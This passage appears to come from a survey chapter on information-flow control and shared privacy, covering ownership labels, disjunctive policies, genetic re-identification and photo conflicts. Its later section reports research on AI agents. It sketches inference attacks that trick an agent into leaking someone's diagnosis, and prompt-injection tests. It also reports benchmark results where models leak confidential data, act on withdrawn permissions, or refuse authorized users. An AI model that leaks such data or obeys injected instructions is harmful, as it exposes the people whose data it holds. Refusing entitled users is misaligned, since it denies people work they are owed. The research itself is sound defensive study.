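|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| m2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Both memories start with z = 0 and have the same sum, so p's relaxed policy still relates them. The public must not be able to tell them apart, but the second program gives 2 in one case and 4 in the other. The program is insecure because p was not willing to release y, even though q was.

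### Swapping address books

One motivating case is a web page that combines services from different companies. Magazinius and colleagues imagine that Gmail and Facebook are willing to swap a user's address books. The policy should permit the swap but prevent Facebook from taking Gmail's address book without providing its own.

A prototype rewrites programs in a small subset of JavaScript before the browser runs them, adding a monitor to each program. Before a release, the monitor checks that every owner with a policy on the data has listed the exact expression, and that the expression still has the value it had when the program started.

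In the address-book test, a and b are two sites' contact lists, and each site agrees to release the combined list to the other. If malicious code puts another secret into b before combining the lists, the second check fails and the program gets stuck. In a second test, a shop offers a discount based on the price and the approximate number of friends to whom a customer has recommended it. The shop receives the computed discount, but if its code copies the exact number of friends, the copy keeps the social network's label.

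The policy in the address-book swap requires both owners to agree. It does not keep the inputs secret, since the combined list contains both of them, and it does not guarantee a fair exchange, since a site could start with an empty list. Magazinius and colleagues mention a related kind of cheating, in which three principals agree to share the average of their figures and one then withdraws its permission. They suggest adding Stephen Chong's required release, a policy under which principals must release what they have promised.

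The monitor blocks some harmless programs. For example, if p has agreed to release x and q has agreed to release y, but neither has listed x + y, the monitor blocks the release of the sum.

The monitor can also leak a little information. In the laundering program, copying y into x leaves the sum unchanged if the two values started equal, so the monitor lets the program finish when it starts from m1 but stops it when it starts from m2. An observer who sees the program finish learns that x and y started equal. The soundness theorem compares only runs that finish, so it does not rule out this leak.

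### Does p's policy still protect x?

In both worked examples, at least one principal's policy hides x and y together. Owners in the decentralized label model would more naturally protect only their own data, with the label {p: p} on x and {q: q} on y. Magazinius and colleagues show how to translate such labels into relations, and p's policy becomes S(x) while q's becomes S(y). Suppose both agree to release x + y to readers p and q. According to their translation table, the relaxed policies at that level are

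S(x) ∩ Ind(x + y) for p, and S(y) ∩ Ind(x + y) for q.

Both of these equal Id. Two memories related by S(x) have the same y. If they also have the same x + y, they have the same x, so they are the same memory. After the release, p's policy no longer protects x at this level. By the same argument, q's policy no longer protects y, and the union of the two policies is still Id.

This is accurate for q, which already knows y and can therefore subtract it from the sum. The monitor also permits the subtraction, because q may read both the sum and y, and the result gets the join of their labels.

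The result is too permissive for an outsider, r, who knows neither input. If p and q agreed to release only the sum to r, the relations at r's level would again reduce to Id and would no longer forbid a program from showing r both x and y. The monitor would still prevent a direct release of either input, because neither owner listed x or y as an expression.

The policy protects x after the release if p hides both variables from the start. S(x, y) ∩ Ind(x + y) still relates m1 and m2, so an observer who sees the sum cannot tell which of them is the real memory. But p then has a policy on y, so q needs p's consent to release y, which is q's own data. In the ⊕ example, A would need a veto over y to prevent B's later release from exposing x. B might well refuse to grant the veto, and it would not cover a copy of y that B kept outside the system.

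### Either secret, but not both

Publishing either y or z alone is harmless, so A could accept a policy weaker than a veto over y, one that permits publishing either value but not both. Such policies are called disjunctive.

*A Quantale of Information* (Hunt and Sands, 2021) gives the example of a law firm that represents both sides of a dispute. The firm may assign a lawyer to either client, but that lawyer must not learn both clients' secrets, a separation that businesses call an ethical wall. The paper also describes secret sharing, in which a system splits a secret into two shares and gives each person only one, because both shares together reveal the secret. The bits y and z are such shares of the secret x. *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* (Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu, 2023) adds a medical database that may release any two of a participant's height, age and weight,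 but not all three, because the full set might identify the person.

A disjunctive policy restricts which pieces of information may be released together. Its "or" differs from the one in a consent formula such as Alice ∨ Bob, which specifies who can authorize a release.

An ordinary lattice cannot express this restriction. Under Denning's rules, a container that may receive each of two inputs may also receive their combination, which an ethical wall forbids. The decentralized label model has the same limitation. If the lawyer may read data labeled {A: lawyer} and data labeled {B: lawyer}, the lawyer may also read data labeled with their join, {A: lawyer; B: lawyer}.

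Escape hatches do not help either, because they cannot require a program to release only one of two expressions, as Sabelfeld and Myers acknowledge. In their example, a program releases either h1 or h2 depending on a public variable. Both expressions have to be escape hatches, so their definition would also accept a program that released both.

Hunt and Sands represent a disjunctive policy by a set of relations instead of a single one. In *Renaming or Tightness*, an August 2026 preprint, Xu, Tao and Tan work out a small case with two one-bit client files, r1 and r2. The possible pairs of values are 00, 01, 10 and 11. An output groups together the pairs that its observer cannot tell apart.

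| The output reveals | Groups of possible files | Permitted by the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {00, 01, 10, 11} | Yes |
| r1 | {00, 01} and {10, 11} | Yes |
| r2 | {00, 10} and {01, 11} | Yes |
| r1 ⊕ r2 | {00, 11} and {01, 10} | No |
| Both files | {00}, {01}, {10} and {11} | No |

The wall permits an output if each of the output's groups is one of the groups for r1 or r2, or a union of such groups that do not overlap. No single relation can express this rule, because a relation fine enough to permit both r1 and r2 would have to separate all four pairs, and it would then permit every output.

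The fourth row is the example from the start of this section. r1 ⊕ r2 reveals nothing about either file individually, but the wall forbids it because it depends on both files.

The groups can come from different relations in different runs. Suppose a flag determines which of two shares a program releases, and the output states which one it is. Over many runs the program depends on both shares, but each run reveals at most one. Conventional analysis would report that the output depends on the flag and both shares, which is true of the program as a whole but omits the limit of one share per run, which matters for the policy.

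### What can a compiler certify?

Hunt and Sands combine permissions with two operations. P ∨ Q permits either P or Q in a given run, and P ⊗ Q permits both together. Unlike joining a label with itself in a lattice, which changes nothing, combining a permission with itself using ⊗ can permit more. If S is the permission to reveal r1 or r2 but not both, then S ⊗ S permits everything, because one output released under S could reveal r1 and another could reveal r2.

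This causes difficulty for a compiler. Xu and colleagues consider a summary s that respects the wall and a program that copies it into two variables:

u := s; w := s

The copies contain no information beyond what is in s, so the program is safe. But a conventional checker labels each variable separately. It gives both u and w the label S and calculates that someone who sees both could learn S ⊗ S, which is everything, so it cannot certify the program.

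Xu and colleagues prove that any sound checker that gives each variable one such label and combines the labels with ⊗ must reject the program, so better rules cannot solve this. Adding temporary variables to the program doesn't help. Checkers for ordinary lattices can analyze a program once in a general form and translate the whole proof into each policy, but that doesn't help here either.

Their solution is to delay applying the policy. The checker first records which sources each variable depends on, so u and w both have the set {s}. To determine what an observer of both can learn, it takes the union, which is still {s}, and only then looks up the label S. The checker can still analyze a program once and test it against many policies, but it can no longer turn the result into a step-by-step proof within each policy's own system.

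The improved checker still rejects a program that reveals two different summaries, s1 and s2, each of which respects the wall. This rejection is correct because one summary might reveal r1 and the other r2.

Xu and colleagues prove these results for a small programming language with a finite set of possible secrets, and they do not report a working tool. They say they used Anthropic's AI assistant, Claude, to cross-check derivations and draft the text, and that they reviewed every proof themselves.

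The impossibility result also does not cover checkers that track the different paths through a program. Ahmadian and colleagues use this approach for programs that query databases. Their prototype, DIVERT, compares the information released along each path with a disjunctive policy before the program runs. They prove the method sound and demonstrate the tool on a test suite and several use cases.

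A checker that examines one program at a time can still miss a breach that involves two. If one program publishes z and another publishes y, each satisfies A's policy of "z or y, but not both", yet together they reveal x. To enforce the policy, the system would have to check the programs together or keep a record of what it has already released.

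## Who owns a fact that concerns several people?

A label records who supplied a piece of data, but not whom the data is about. Often these are the same person, as when Bob gives WebTax his own income data. When they are different people, the supplier can release their own data and expose the person it describes, who has no policy on it.

Suppose Nora takes a genetic test, stores the result under the label {Nora: Nora}, and then publishes it. She is authorized to remove her own policy, and the file has no others. But her brother Tom shares about half of her DNA, so anyone who reads the file also learns a good deal about him. In the ⊕ example, A could have refused to release the joint result, but Tom supplied no data, so the system doesn't require his permission.

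Nora is the source of the file, and she and Tom are both its subjects. Privacy researchers call this interdependent privacy, because what people know about one person depends partly on what others disclose.

### How much a sister's genome gives away

Relatives share long stretches of DNA because they inherited them from the same ancestors. The share halves with each degree of relationship, so relatives of degree d share 2^−d of their DNA on average (Williams, 2025, *The rate of identical-by-descent segment sharing between close and distant relatives*).

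| Relationship | Degree | Average share of DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child | 1 | 50% |
| Full siblings | 1 | 50% |
| First cousins | 3 | 12.5% |
| Second cousins | 5 | 3.1% |
| Third cousins | 7 | 0.8% |

The figure is exact only for parent and child. *Biobank-scale genotype similarity search and dynamic patient-matched cohort creation with GenoSiS* gives ranges of under 40% to over 60% for full siblings and 5% to 20% for cousins.

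Cassa, Schmidt and colleagues (2008), in *My sister's keeper?*, tested how well one sibling's genetic variants predict the other's. They predicted the second sibling's variants correctly 91.9% of the time at sites in the genome where the first sibling had two copies of the common variant and the rare variant had a frequency of at most 20%.

Part of that accuracy has nothing to do with the sibling. If the rare variant has a frequency of exactly 20%, a random person has two common copies with probability 0.8² = 0.64, so a guesser with no family data would be right 64% of the time. Siblings inherit the same copies from both parents a quarter of the time, from just one parent half the time, and from neither a quarter of the time. If Nora has two common copies, the probability that Tom does too is therefore

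¼ + ½ × 0.8 + ¼ × 0.64 = 0.81.

Nora's file raises the guesser's accuracy at this site from 64% to 81%. The gain at one site is modest, but her file covers hundreds of thousands of sites.

### Finding a person through a distant cousin

Much less shared DNA is enough to identify someone. In 2018, the FBI was looking for the Golden State Killer, a serial murderer in California. Investigators uploaded a DNA profile from a crime scene to GEDmatch, a website where people compare their test results to find relatives. They found a match with a distant cousin, and a team that included five genealogists took four months to trace the killer from that match.

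In *Identity inference of genomic data using long-range familial searches*, Erlich, Shor and colleagues (2018) used data from 1.28 million people who had taken consumer DNA tests. They projected that about 60% of searches for people of European descent would find a third cousin or closer relative. Third cousins share a pair of great-great-grandparents, and many have never met.

An investigator who has found a cousin still has to identify the person among the cousin's relatives. *Re-identification of genomic data using long range familial searches* (2018), a preprint by the same researchers, estimates how quickly the search could be narrowed. A third-cousin match leaves about 850 relatives to consider. Knowing where the person lives to within 100 miles excludes 57% of them on average, and knowing the person's age to within ten years excludes 91% of the rest. That leaves 33 people, and knowing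 the person's sex leaves 16 or 17. With the exact year of birth instead of a ten-year range, only one or two remain.

The researchers also estimated that a database covering 2% of a population would contain a third cousin or closer relative of nearly everyone in that population. Their model assumes that the database is a random sample, and an investigator still needs good family records to identify the person from a match. Even so, the other 98% can do very little to protect themselves. Any one of Tom's 850 or so relatives at that distance could make him traceable by uploading a file, and he probably couldn't name most of them.

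As a partial remedy, Erlich and colleagues proposed that testing companies digitally sign the files they give their customers. A website could then refuse to run searches for files without a valid signature, such as a profile that a police laboratory made from crime-scene DNA. In the label model's terms, this is an integrity check. It limits who can search the database without the website's cooperation, but it gives relatives no say over what data the database contains.

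### The 23andMe breach

In 2023, an attacker broke into customer accounts at 23andMe, a genetic-testing company, by trying passwords stolen from other websites. *Joint investigation into a data breach at 23andMe* (2025), which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada conducted with the UK Information Commissioner, found that the attacker entered 18,222 accounts. The breach affected 6,984,430 customers.

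The difference came mainly from an optional feature called DNA Relatives. An account with it switched on displayed the profiles of 1,500 or 5,000 genetic relatives, depending on the subscription. The breach exposed 5,497,376 of these profiles and another 1,468,791 family-tree profiles, together about 380 other customers for each account the attacker entered. The relatives' profiles contained names, birth years, locations and ethnic origins, and some also showed how much DNA the relative shared with the account holder. The attacker took very little raw DNA data. 23andMe eventually said the attacker had downloaded it for four people, a figure the regulators did not verify.

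Unlike Tom, these customers had opted in to sharing their profiles, and the attacker could not have seen them otherwise. In effect, each customer had accepted thousands of relatives as readers. A customer with a strong password was still exposed if one of those relatives had reused an old password, and about 78% of customers relied on a password alone.

### Photographs and messages

The same problem arises on social media, where one person can post information about another. Such and Criado, in *Multiparty Privacy in Social Media*, describe a man whose friend congratulated him in an online comment on getting into a master's program. The man hadn't told his employer, who was also one of his online contacts, so he rushed to remove the comment.

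In *Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (2017), Such, Porter and colleagues surveyed 1,033 people in the United States about the last photo that had caused a conflict of this kind. They randomly assigned participants to one of two questionnaires. The 496 "uploaders" described a photo they had posted, and the 537 "co-owners" described a photo of themselves that somebody else had posted.

Among the co-owners, 96% said that nobody had asked for their opinion or permission before posting, and 90% of the uploaders admitted that they hadn't asked. About 70% of each group rated their conflict as mild, at 1 or 2 on a five-point severity scale. The conflicts arose mainly between people who were close, and the people in group photos were usually family or friends.

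In about three-quarters of the cases, either the uploader removed the photo or nobody did anything. Removing the photo resolved the conflict in all 338 cases, while around 70% of conflicts stayed unresolved when nobody acted. Uploaders compromised in only 31 cases, by replacing the photo, cropping it or blurring a face, but this resolved the conflict every time.

Uploaders considered 86% of their conflicts resolved, compared with 54% for co-owners. The two groups described different photos, so this gap doesn't measure disagreement about the same cases. Part of the gap exists because 53% of the co-owners never complained, often to avoid upsetting anybody, and uploaders are unlikely to hear about these conflicts. But even the co-owners who did complain considered only 74% of their conflicts resolved. The survey can't show how often photos cause conflicts, since it asked everyone to describe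 one.

### Five rules for one photograph

Most social media sites let only the uploader choose a photo's audience. People in the photo can remove the tag that links it to their profile, but the photo stays visible to everyone the uploader chose.

Researchers have proposed several alternatives, and a small example shows how they differ. Alice wants to post a photo of herself, Bob and Charlie. Four other people might see it, and the three friends have different preferences:

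- Alice accepts Dana, Erik, Fay and Gus.
- Bob accepts Dana and Erik.
- Charlie accepts Dana and Fay.

| Rule | Who else can see the photo |
|---|---|
| The uploader decides | Dana, Erik, Fay and Gus |
| Anyone in the photo can veto the whole post | Nobody, because Bob and Charlie object to Alice's audience |
| Majority vote on each viewer | Dana, Erik and Fay |
| Strictest rule: only viewers whom everyone accepts | Dana |
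| Negotiation | Whoever they agree on, perhaps Dana and Erik if Charlie gives way on Erik and Alice gives up Fay and Gus |

If each friend owned a policy on the photo, the decentralized label model would give the same result as the strictest rule. The effective readers would be Dana and the friends, if each friend also listed the other two.

Now suppose that the photo shows Bob drunk and that Fay is his manager. Majority voting lets Fay see it, because Alice and Charlie outvote Bob. Such and Criado's main objection to majority voting is that it counts each vote equally even when one person bears nearly all the harm. A veto protects Bob, but Such and Criado warn that vetoing every disputed item would deprive users of many of the benefits of sharing. A veto would also give Charlie's mild dislike of Erik as much weight as Bob's fear for his job.

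An auction can take account of how much each person cares. Pang and Zhang, in *A New Access Control Scheme for Facebook-style Social Networks*, credit Squicciarini and colleagues with a version based on the Clarke tax, in which anyone whose bid changes the outcome pays what the others lose as a result. Suppose Alice bids 4 units of play money to let Fay see the photo, Charlie bids 1, and Bob bids 10 to keep her out. Bob wins by 10 to 5 and pays 5, the amount Alice and Charlie lose. Exaggerating wouldn't help him, since a higher bid wouldn't change what he pays and could make him win an auction he would rather lose. But people would have to understand this mechanism and put a value on every photo they appear in.

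Other designs try to avoid making one decision for the whole photo. One of them blurs faces separately for each viewer, so that Erik would see Alice and Bob, Fay would see Alice and Charlie, and Gus would see only Alice. This respects everyone's list, but it spoils the picture, and Fay might still recognize Bob by his jacket. Adaptive systems estimate how sensitive the photo is and how the people involved are related, then choose a stricter or looser rule. They need software that can predict what would embarrass Bob, and even his friends often can't do that. In the survey by Such and colleagues, even uploaders who had thought about the other people before posting failed to predict the complaint.

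### Control, co-ownership and the norms of a setting

Each of these rules assigns the decision to someone without giving a reason why that person should have it. Three theories of privacy offer different answers.

Alan Westin gave the best-known account of privacy as control in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). In his view, people should be able to determine when, how and to what extent others learn about them. The decentralized label model suits this view because each policy has one owner, who has final say over it. The view has the great practical advantage of identifying whom to ask for permission. But it supports both sides in the case of Nora's genome, because she doesn't fully control information about herself if she needs Tom's permission to publish, and he doesn't fully control information about himself if she can publish without it.

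In Sandra Petronio's theory of communication privacy management, people regard private information as their own, and anyone they tell becomes a co-owner with responsibilities for it. The co-owners then need common rules about who else may know, how much those people may learn, and how freely each co-owner may act alone. Petronio calls it "boundary turbulence" when the rules break down or the co-owners never settled them. The congratulatory comment is an example, since the two friends apparently had no rule about the employer.

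Her theory explains why so many of the conflicts in the photo survey arose between people who trusted each other, since they share the most information and often leave the rules unspoken. It is harder to apply to a genome, because Tom never confided in Nora, and any claim he has on her file comes from the parents they share. The theory also mainly describes how people manage shared information, so it is of limited help when two co-owners sincerely disagree about the rules.

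In her theory of contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum argues that a flow of information is appropriate when it follows the norms of its social setting. To describe a flow, one must specify the sender, the recipient, the subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which it passes, such as confidentiality. The theory doesn't rely on ownership, and the owner's consent is only one of many possible conditions. A decentralized label has fields for owners and readers but not for the subject.

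On this view, Nora can tell her doctor about heart disease in the family without asking Tom, because doctors have long relied on family histories and keep them confidential. Publishing her genome is a different flow, and her ownership of the file doesn't make it acceptable. In the Golden State Killer case, the cousin chose to upload the data, which might satisfy someone who thinks of privacy as the cousin's control over it. Nissenbaum would also ask whether information people provided to find relatives should pass into a criminal investigation.

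GEDmatch responded to the case by revising its policy. According to *The law of genetic privacy*, the new policy specifically allowed police to upload data to identify the perpetrators of homicide or sexual assault. Whether police can run a search depends on its purpose, and no relative has to approve it.

The GEDmatch case is also difficult for Nissenbaum because genealogy websites were too new to have settled norms on police searches. Someone had to choose a norm, and the site's operators did. She proposes judging a new flow by how well it serves the purposes and values of its setting. That may be the right test, but people will apply it differently, and a compiler can't check it by comparing two labels.

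Established norms can also be unfair. A family might expect a daughter to keep quiet about an inherited illness so that her siblings can marry well. A rule that makes her the owner of her diagnosis protects her against that expectation. That protection is probably the strongest argument for keeping owners in the theory.

### Making the subjects owners

Someone who wants to keep owned labels can reply that the model never required the owner to be the source. Whoever labels an input channel can name any owners they like. In Myers and Liskov's medical study, the patient owns the history even though doctors presumably wrote much of it. A laboratory could adopt a similar convention and label Nora's results

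{Nora: Nora; Tom: Nora}.

Nora can read the file, but she can't publish it without Tom's authority. The ordinary rules then protect Tom just as they protect any other owner, and the model needs no changes.

This answer works well for a photo of three friends, who can agree on a convention. Even there, each new owner adds a veto. If each friend independently agrees to a release 90% of the time, all three agree 73% of the time.

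For a genome, the number of vetoes soon becomes absurd. Suppose the laboratory gave a policy to each of the roughly 850 relatives who are about as close to Nora as a third cousin. If each of them independently agreed with probability 0.99, the chance that they would all agree is

0.99^850 ≈ 0.0002,

or about 1 in 5,000. Some of the 850 would be dead and others not yet born. The laboratory could include only parents, siblings and children, but it was through a distant cousin that the FBI found its suspect. A consent formula that required only some of the relatives to agree would make a release easier, at the expense of those who refused.

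The laboratory would also have to know who the subjects are. Such and colleagues point out that most proposed systems for shared photos assume that the co-owners are known in advance. Their participants described complaints from parents about pictures of their children, from a man whose cracked windshield was visible, and from a woman tagged as a joke in a photo of a crab. A website would need to recognize every face to find even the obvious subjects, so protecting their personal data would require collecting more of it. If Nora's genetic file arrived with a policy owned by a half-brother she had never heard of, the label itself would reveal that he exists.

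GEDmatch has a simpler rule, which requires people who upload someone else's data to have that person's permission or legal authority. *The law of genetic privacy* notes that it is unclear how the site would enforce this. The rule does not require permission from the person's relatives.

A convention also binds only those who adopt it. Nora could take a second test with a company that labels her results {Nora: Nora}. Even if she didn't, a cousin's file could reveal information about Tom without containing any data from Nora's file, so no join would add Tom's policy to the cousin's label.

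The laboratory could reduce the number of vetoes by settling some permissions in advance. With the label

{Nora: Nora, Doctor; Tom: Nora, Doctor},

Nora's doctor can read the results without new consent from Tom, while releasing them to a public database still requires it. That would remove much of the everyday burden, at least between siblings. But to write such a label, the laboratory has to decide that a doctor is an acceptable recipient of Tom's genetic information and a public database is not. The laboratory would have to rely on medical norms for that choice, because ownership doesn't settle it.

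## How do AI agents that act for different people use such labels?

Nora, Tom and the others have so far decided for themselves what to release. Many people now leave some of these decisions to AI agents. An agent is a large language model with software that lets it use tools such as email, files and web searches. The model chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again until it has finished the task.

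### When nobody commands all the agents

*MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) defines a session as multi-principal if two or more independent principals each have at least one agent in it and no principal has authority over the others' agents. In its example, Alice and Bob work on the same software. Alice's agent fixes a login bug while Bob's agent reorganizes the same files. If both agents worked for one person, that person could settle any conflict between them. Here, Alice and Bob have to agree, follow a rule they accepted earlier, or go to an arbiter they both recognize.

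MPAC is a protocol for such sessions. Agents announce what they intend to change, and a coordinator reports overlaps so that the principals or their arbiter can resolve them. This prevents agents from silently overwriting each other's work, but Alice's agent might still read something in her private files and repeat it to Bob's agent.

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish three situations: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share an environment under agreed rules, or agents meet on public infrastructure that nobody governs centrally. Owned labels seem to fit the second situation best. A single organization can often manage with a central classification, and on the open internet nobody can make a stranger's agent respect a label.

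Several people may also share one agent, such as an assistant in a company's group chat. That agent receives everyone's information and has to keep each person's information separate.

### Why labels spread inside a language model

Jif's compiler can follow each value because the program specifies which variables contribute to which results. A language model instead processes its whole context (the instructions, messages, files and tool results it has received) as one sequence of text, and any part of the context may affect any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) therefore lists separating different sources inside a model as an unsolved research problem. Until somebody solves it, a cautious system must assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the context.

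Suppose Alice's agent reads her calendar, labeled {Alice: Alice}, and a confidential message from Bob, labeled {Bob: Alice, Bob}. She then asks it to book a dentist's appointment. The booking request gets the label

{Alice: Alice; Bob: Alice, Bob}.

The agent can't send the request to the dentist unless Bob agrees, even though his message had nothing to do with the appointment. If the agent has a persistent memory, the restriction may also carry over to its later tasks.

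Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, mention two earlier ways to slow this growth. A system can hide sensitive data from the model, or pass on only the labels of inputs that seem to have influenced the output. They study how much arranging the agents better would help.

Gregory and colleagues simulated 1,000 random tasks, each with 20 tool calls shared among five agents. Some calls depended on the results of others. The simulation had two labels, low and high, and no declassification, so an agent that received high-sensitivity information kept the high label for the rest of the task. They measured lost utility as the share of tool calls that introduced sensitive information or ran under the high label. A strict system might block these calls, so the measure indicates how much work is at risk rather than how many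 tasks fail.

They compared ten network shapes: a mesh in which every agent can contact every other, a ring, a star, a hierarchy, five random networks, and a baseline with only the links each task needs. They left the baseline out of the correlations because its links vary from task to task. Across the other nine, lost utility had a rank correlation of −0.96 with density, the share of possible direct links that a network contains.

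Labels spread less when more agents are directly linked, because agents without a direct link have to communicate through others, and every agent that forwards a sensitive message takes on its label. With four sensitive calls out of 20, the star lost about 5 percentage points more than the baseline and the ring about 3, while the mesh did as well as the baseline.

Dividing the work among more agents also reduced the loss, but it increases the number of links to monitor, from 10 in a mesh of five agents to 190 in a mesh of 20. Giving the sensitive calls to only a few agents reduced the loss too. None of these changes prevented it entirely, and even the baseline lost utility. Gregory and colleagues conclude that agent systems also need a way to declassify.

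The simulation runs no language model, and its labels have no owners. The lack of owners probably makes the growth look milder than it would be among agents with different principals. With only two labels, an agent that already has the high label faces no further restriction when it reads another person's secret, whereas with owned labels each new owner adds a veto. But owners can also release their data, and the simulation can't show how often they would.

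### Does the label record whose restriction it is?

If labels keep growing, somebody has to be able to make exceptions. Recent designs differ in who can do this and in whether the label identifies that person.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, give each label a set of permitted readers R and a level of trust t. Two labels combine as

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

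No one can read a result computed from Bob's tax figures and Preparer's database, because its readers are {Bob} ∩ {Preparer}, which is the empty set. This protects both inputs, but without separate reader lists, Preparer can't release the form to Bob unless Bob consents again.

In APPA, an exception does not change the agent's label. If the system blocks an action, it can refer the action to an authority the operators registered in advance. This authority may be a fixed rule, a human reviewer or another model, and it can approve that exact action once, within limits the operators set. The system can also require approval from several authorities. Operators could therefore register both Bob and Preparer, but would have to specify outside the label which of them must approve which action.

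APPA also limits label growth by letting an agent create a temporary branch to read untrusted material. The branch might return only a ticket number and a severity level from a fixed list, and the system then discards the rest of what the branch read. The severity level could still be false, and even a choice from a short list can leak a little information, so the operators must decide how to label the answer.

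Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA on 20 simulated office workflows. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, APPA completed 88% of the runs and no attack succeeded. The completion rate fell to 56.5% without the temporary branches and to 35.0% without the plans for how an agent should proceed after a refusal.

In *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), the agent acts by writing Haskell programs, which a type checker must accept before they run. The researchers control information flow with LIO, an existing Haskell library, and disjunction category labels, which identify the principals whose consent a release requires. The developer chooses which functions the agent's programs may use, so in practice the developer would also decide whether the agent receives any principal's privilege.

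LIO can run part of a program separately and return the result in a sealed container. For example, one agent can have a second agent read untrusted data and write a message. The first agent then passes the sealed message to a sending tool, which checks the message's label. The first agent never reads the message, so its own label doesn't change.

Zhou and colleagues tested this system against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They simulated the worst case by making the agents that read such material obey the attacker. With the policies on, the system resisted all 735 attacks for each of four models, compared with between 425 and 621 without them. However, the agents completed fewer of the 735 tasks with the policies (between 294 and 351) than without them (between 494 and 558). The test mainly concerned integrity and didn't cover whether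 two owners could agree to release a joint result.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that labels sensitive records by owner and determines the owner from where each record came from. In the paper's example, Jane's agent holds a mental health diagnosis that belongs to Mark, and his ex-wife, Emily, tries to obtain it. Mark owns the diagnosis even though the agent acts for Jane, so the label protects the person the information is about, as Tom was not protected when Nora published her genome.

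Emily can get the diagnosis without asking for it directly. She can give the agent a shared page that mixes true and false statements about Mark and ask it to clean up the page. If the agent refuses to delete a statement, she can infer that it is true. Shim and colleagues devised three such attacks, which extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the protected items from an agent whose defense relied on the model to detect requests for information.

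FlowSeal instead checks every attempt to write or share data, whether or not the model has detected a risk. One part of the system helps the agent obtain the owner's consent. A separate language model call compares the protected records with the proposed output, and its input excludes the conversation that Emily can influence. Leakage was at most 3.3% across the researchers' tests, but this comparison can still be wrong about what an output reveals. Shim and colleagues also formalize the problem with only one data subject, so their formalization does not cover a summary that draws on two people's records and may need consent from both.

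*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) avoids mixing users' information in a shared agent by giving each user a separate context and checking permissions outside the model. The organization's declared policy determines what each user may see, and the people who supplied the data have no separate control over access. The system also searches each response for restricted text before the user receives it, though a paraphrase that isn't on its list could presumably get through.

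| System | What it records | Who can make an exception | Does it identify the owner of each restriction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPA | One set of readers and a trust level | Authorities that the operators registered, for one action at a time | No |
| Language-Based Agent Control | A formula of principals | A program with the necessary privileges | Yes, as the principals whose consent is needed |
| FlowSeal | The owner of each sensitive record | The data subject, with a model checking what the output reveals | Yes, but for only one data subject |
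| Harness-MU | What each user may see | Whoever sets the organization's policy | No |

None of these systems has the full decentralized label, with a separate list of readers for each owner. Language-Based Agent Control comes closest. The others may be adequate for a company that governs all its own agents. When the principals are independent, a label without owners leaves the operators to decide whose consent counts, so everyone has to trust the operators.

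### Do current agents keep people's information apart?

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models as shared assistants. In one set of tests, the model controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database that a human resources director may see but an engineer may not. Some users lie about their authorization or pretend to be someone else. A privacy score measures whether the model avoids unauthorized disclosure, and a utility score measures whether it still helps authorized users.

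| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.6 | 73.9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol protected the data partly by withholding answers from people who were entitled to them. GLM-5.3 achieved the best balance of the models in the table. Privacy also tended to decline as a conversation continued. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

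Part of the problem may be that the interfaces Yang and colleagues tested have only one role for users, so the researchers had to combine everyone's messages into a single text and mark who wrote each part. The scenarios are synthetic, and another language model played the users. Even so, the decline during longer conversations suggests that an agent that protects a secret once may still reveal it later.

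A second test, *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), gave agents more ways to leak information. It ran complete agent systems with memory, files and tools through 208 scenarios. Each agent represented one user and dealt with other people in one or more communities. For instance, an agent might belong to both a health support group and a workplace group, and have to keep what it learned in the first from reaching the second. The researchers recorded an owner and a source community for every protected item and judged the agents' actions by hidden authorization rules.

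The tests covered 13 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent. The share of scenarios with a privacy violation ranged from 29.33% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in the OpenClaw agent system to 96.15% for DeepSeek 4.1 Flash in Hermes, another agent system. Twelve of the 13 combinations still completed the legitimate part of the task more than 85% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 99.9 for privacy as a shared assistant, committed violations in 41.35% of scenarios when run in OpenAI's Codex and 55.29% when run in Hermes. The two studies measure different things, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the contrast suggests that protecting one database in conversation is much easier than controlling every file, memory and message an agent handles. The gap between Codex and Hermes also shows that the software around a model affects privacy.

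Almost half of the scenarios changed the community before the test, for example by removing a member or merging two groups. Violations were most common after mergers, at 72.12% on average, and least common after a member's removal, at 47.12%. Chen and colleagues classified 795 security failures after such changes. In 29.9% of them, the agent continued earlier work as if the boundary had not changed. In another 19.4%, it acted on a withdrawn permission.

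Owned labels would not automatically prevent the failures after mergers. Suppose Alice shares her notes with a support group under the label {Alice: Alice, Group}. If a merger makes every member of the new community act for Group, they can all read her old notes, and the relabeling rule treats this as safe. Under the benchmark's rules, broader collaboration alone does not authorize disclosing information that was already protected. To follow those rules, the administrators would have to create a new group principal for the merged community and leave the old one unchanged.

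Chen and colleagues also tried telling the agents to respect community boundaries. With DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, this reduced violations in OpenClaw from 82.69% to 58.65%, but in Hermes they stayed at 96.15%. Such an instruction is just more text in the model's context, so it can't replace a check that runs before the information leaves.

### Who must sign before an agent acts?

Some actions, such as payments from a shared account, need approval from several principals. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three questions about such an action: which agents can pass messages to each other, whose signatures authorize the action, and which agents can ask a tool to carry it out. For example, an agent that forwards an approval may not have the right to give one.

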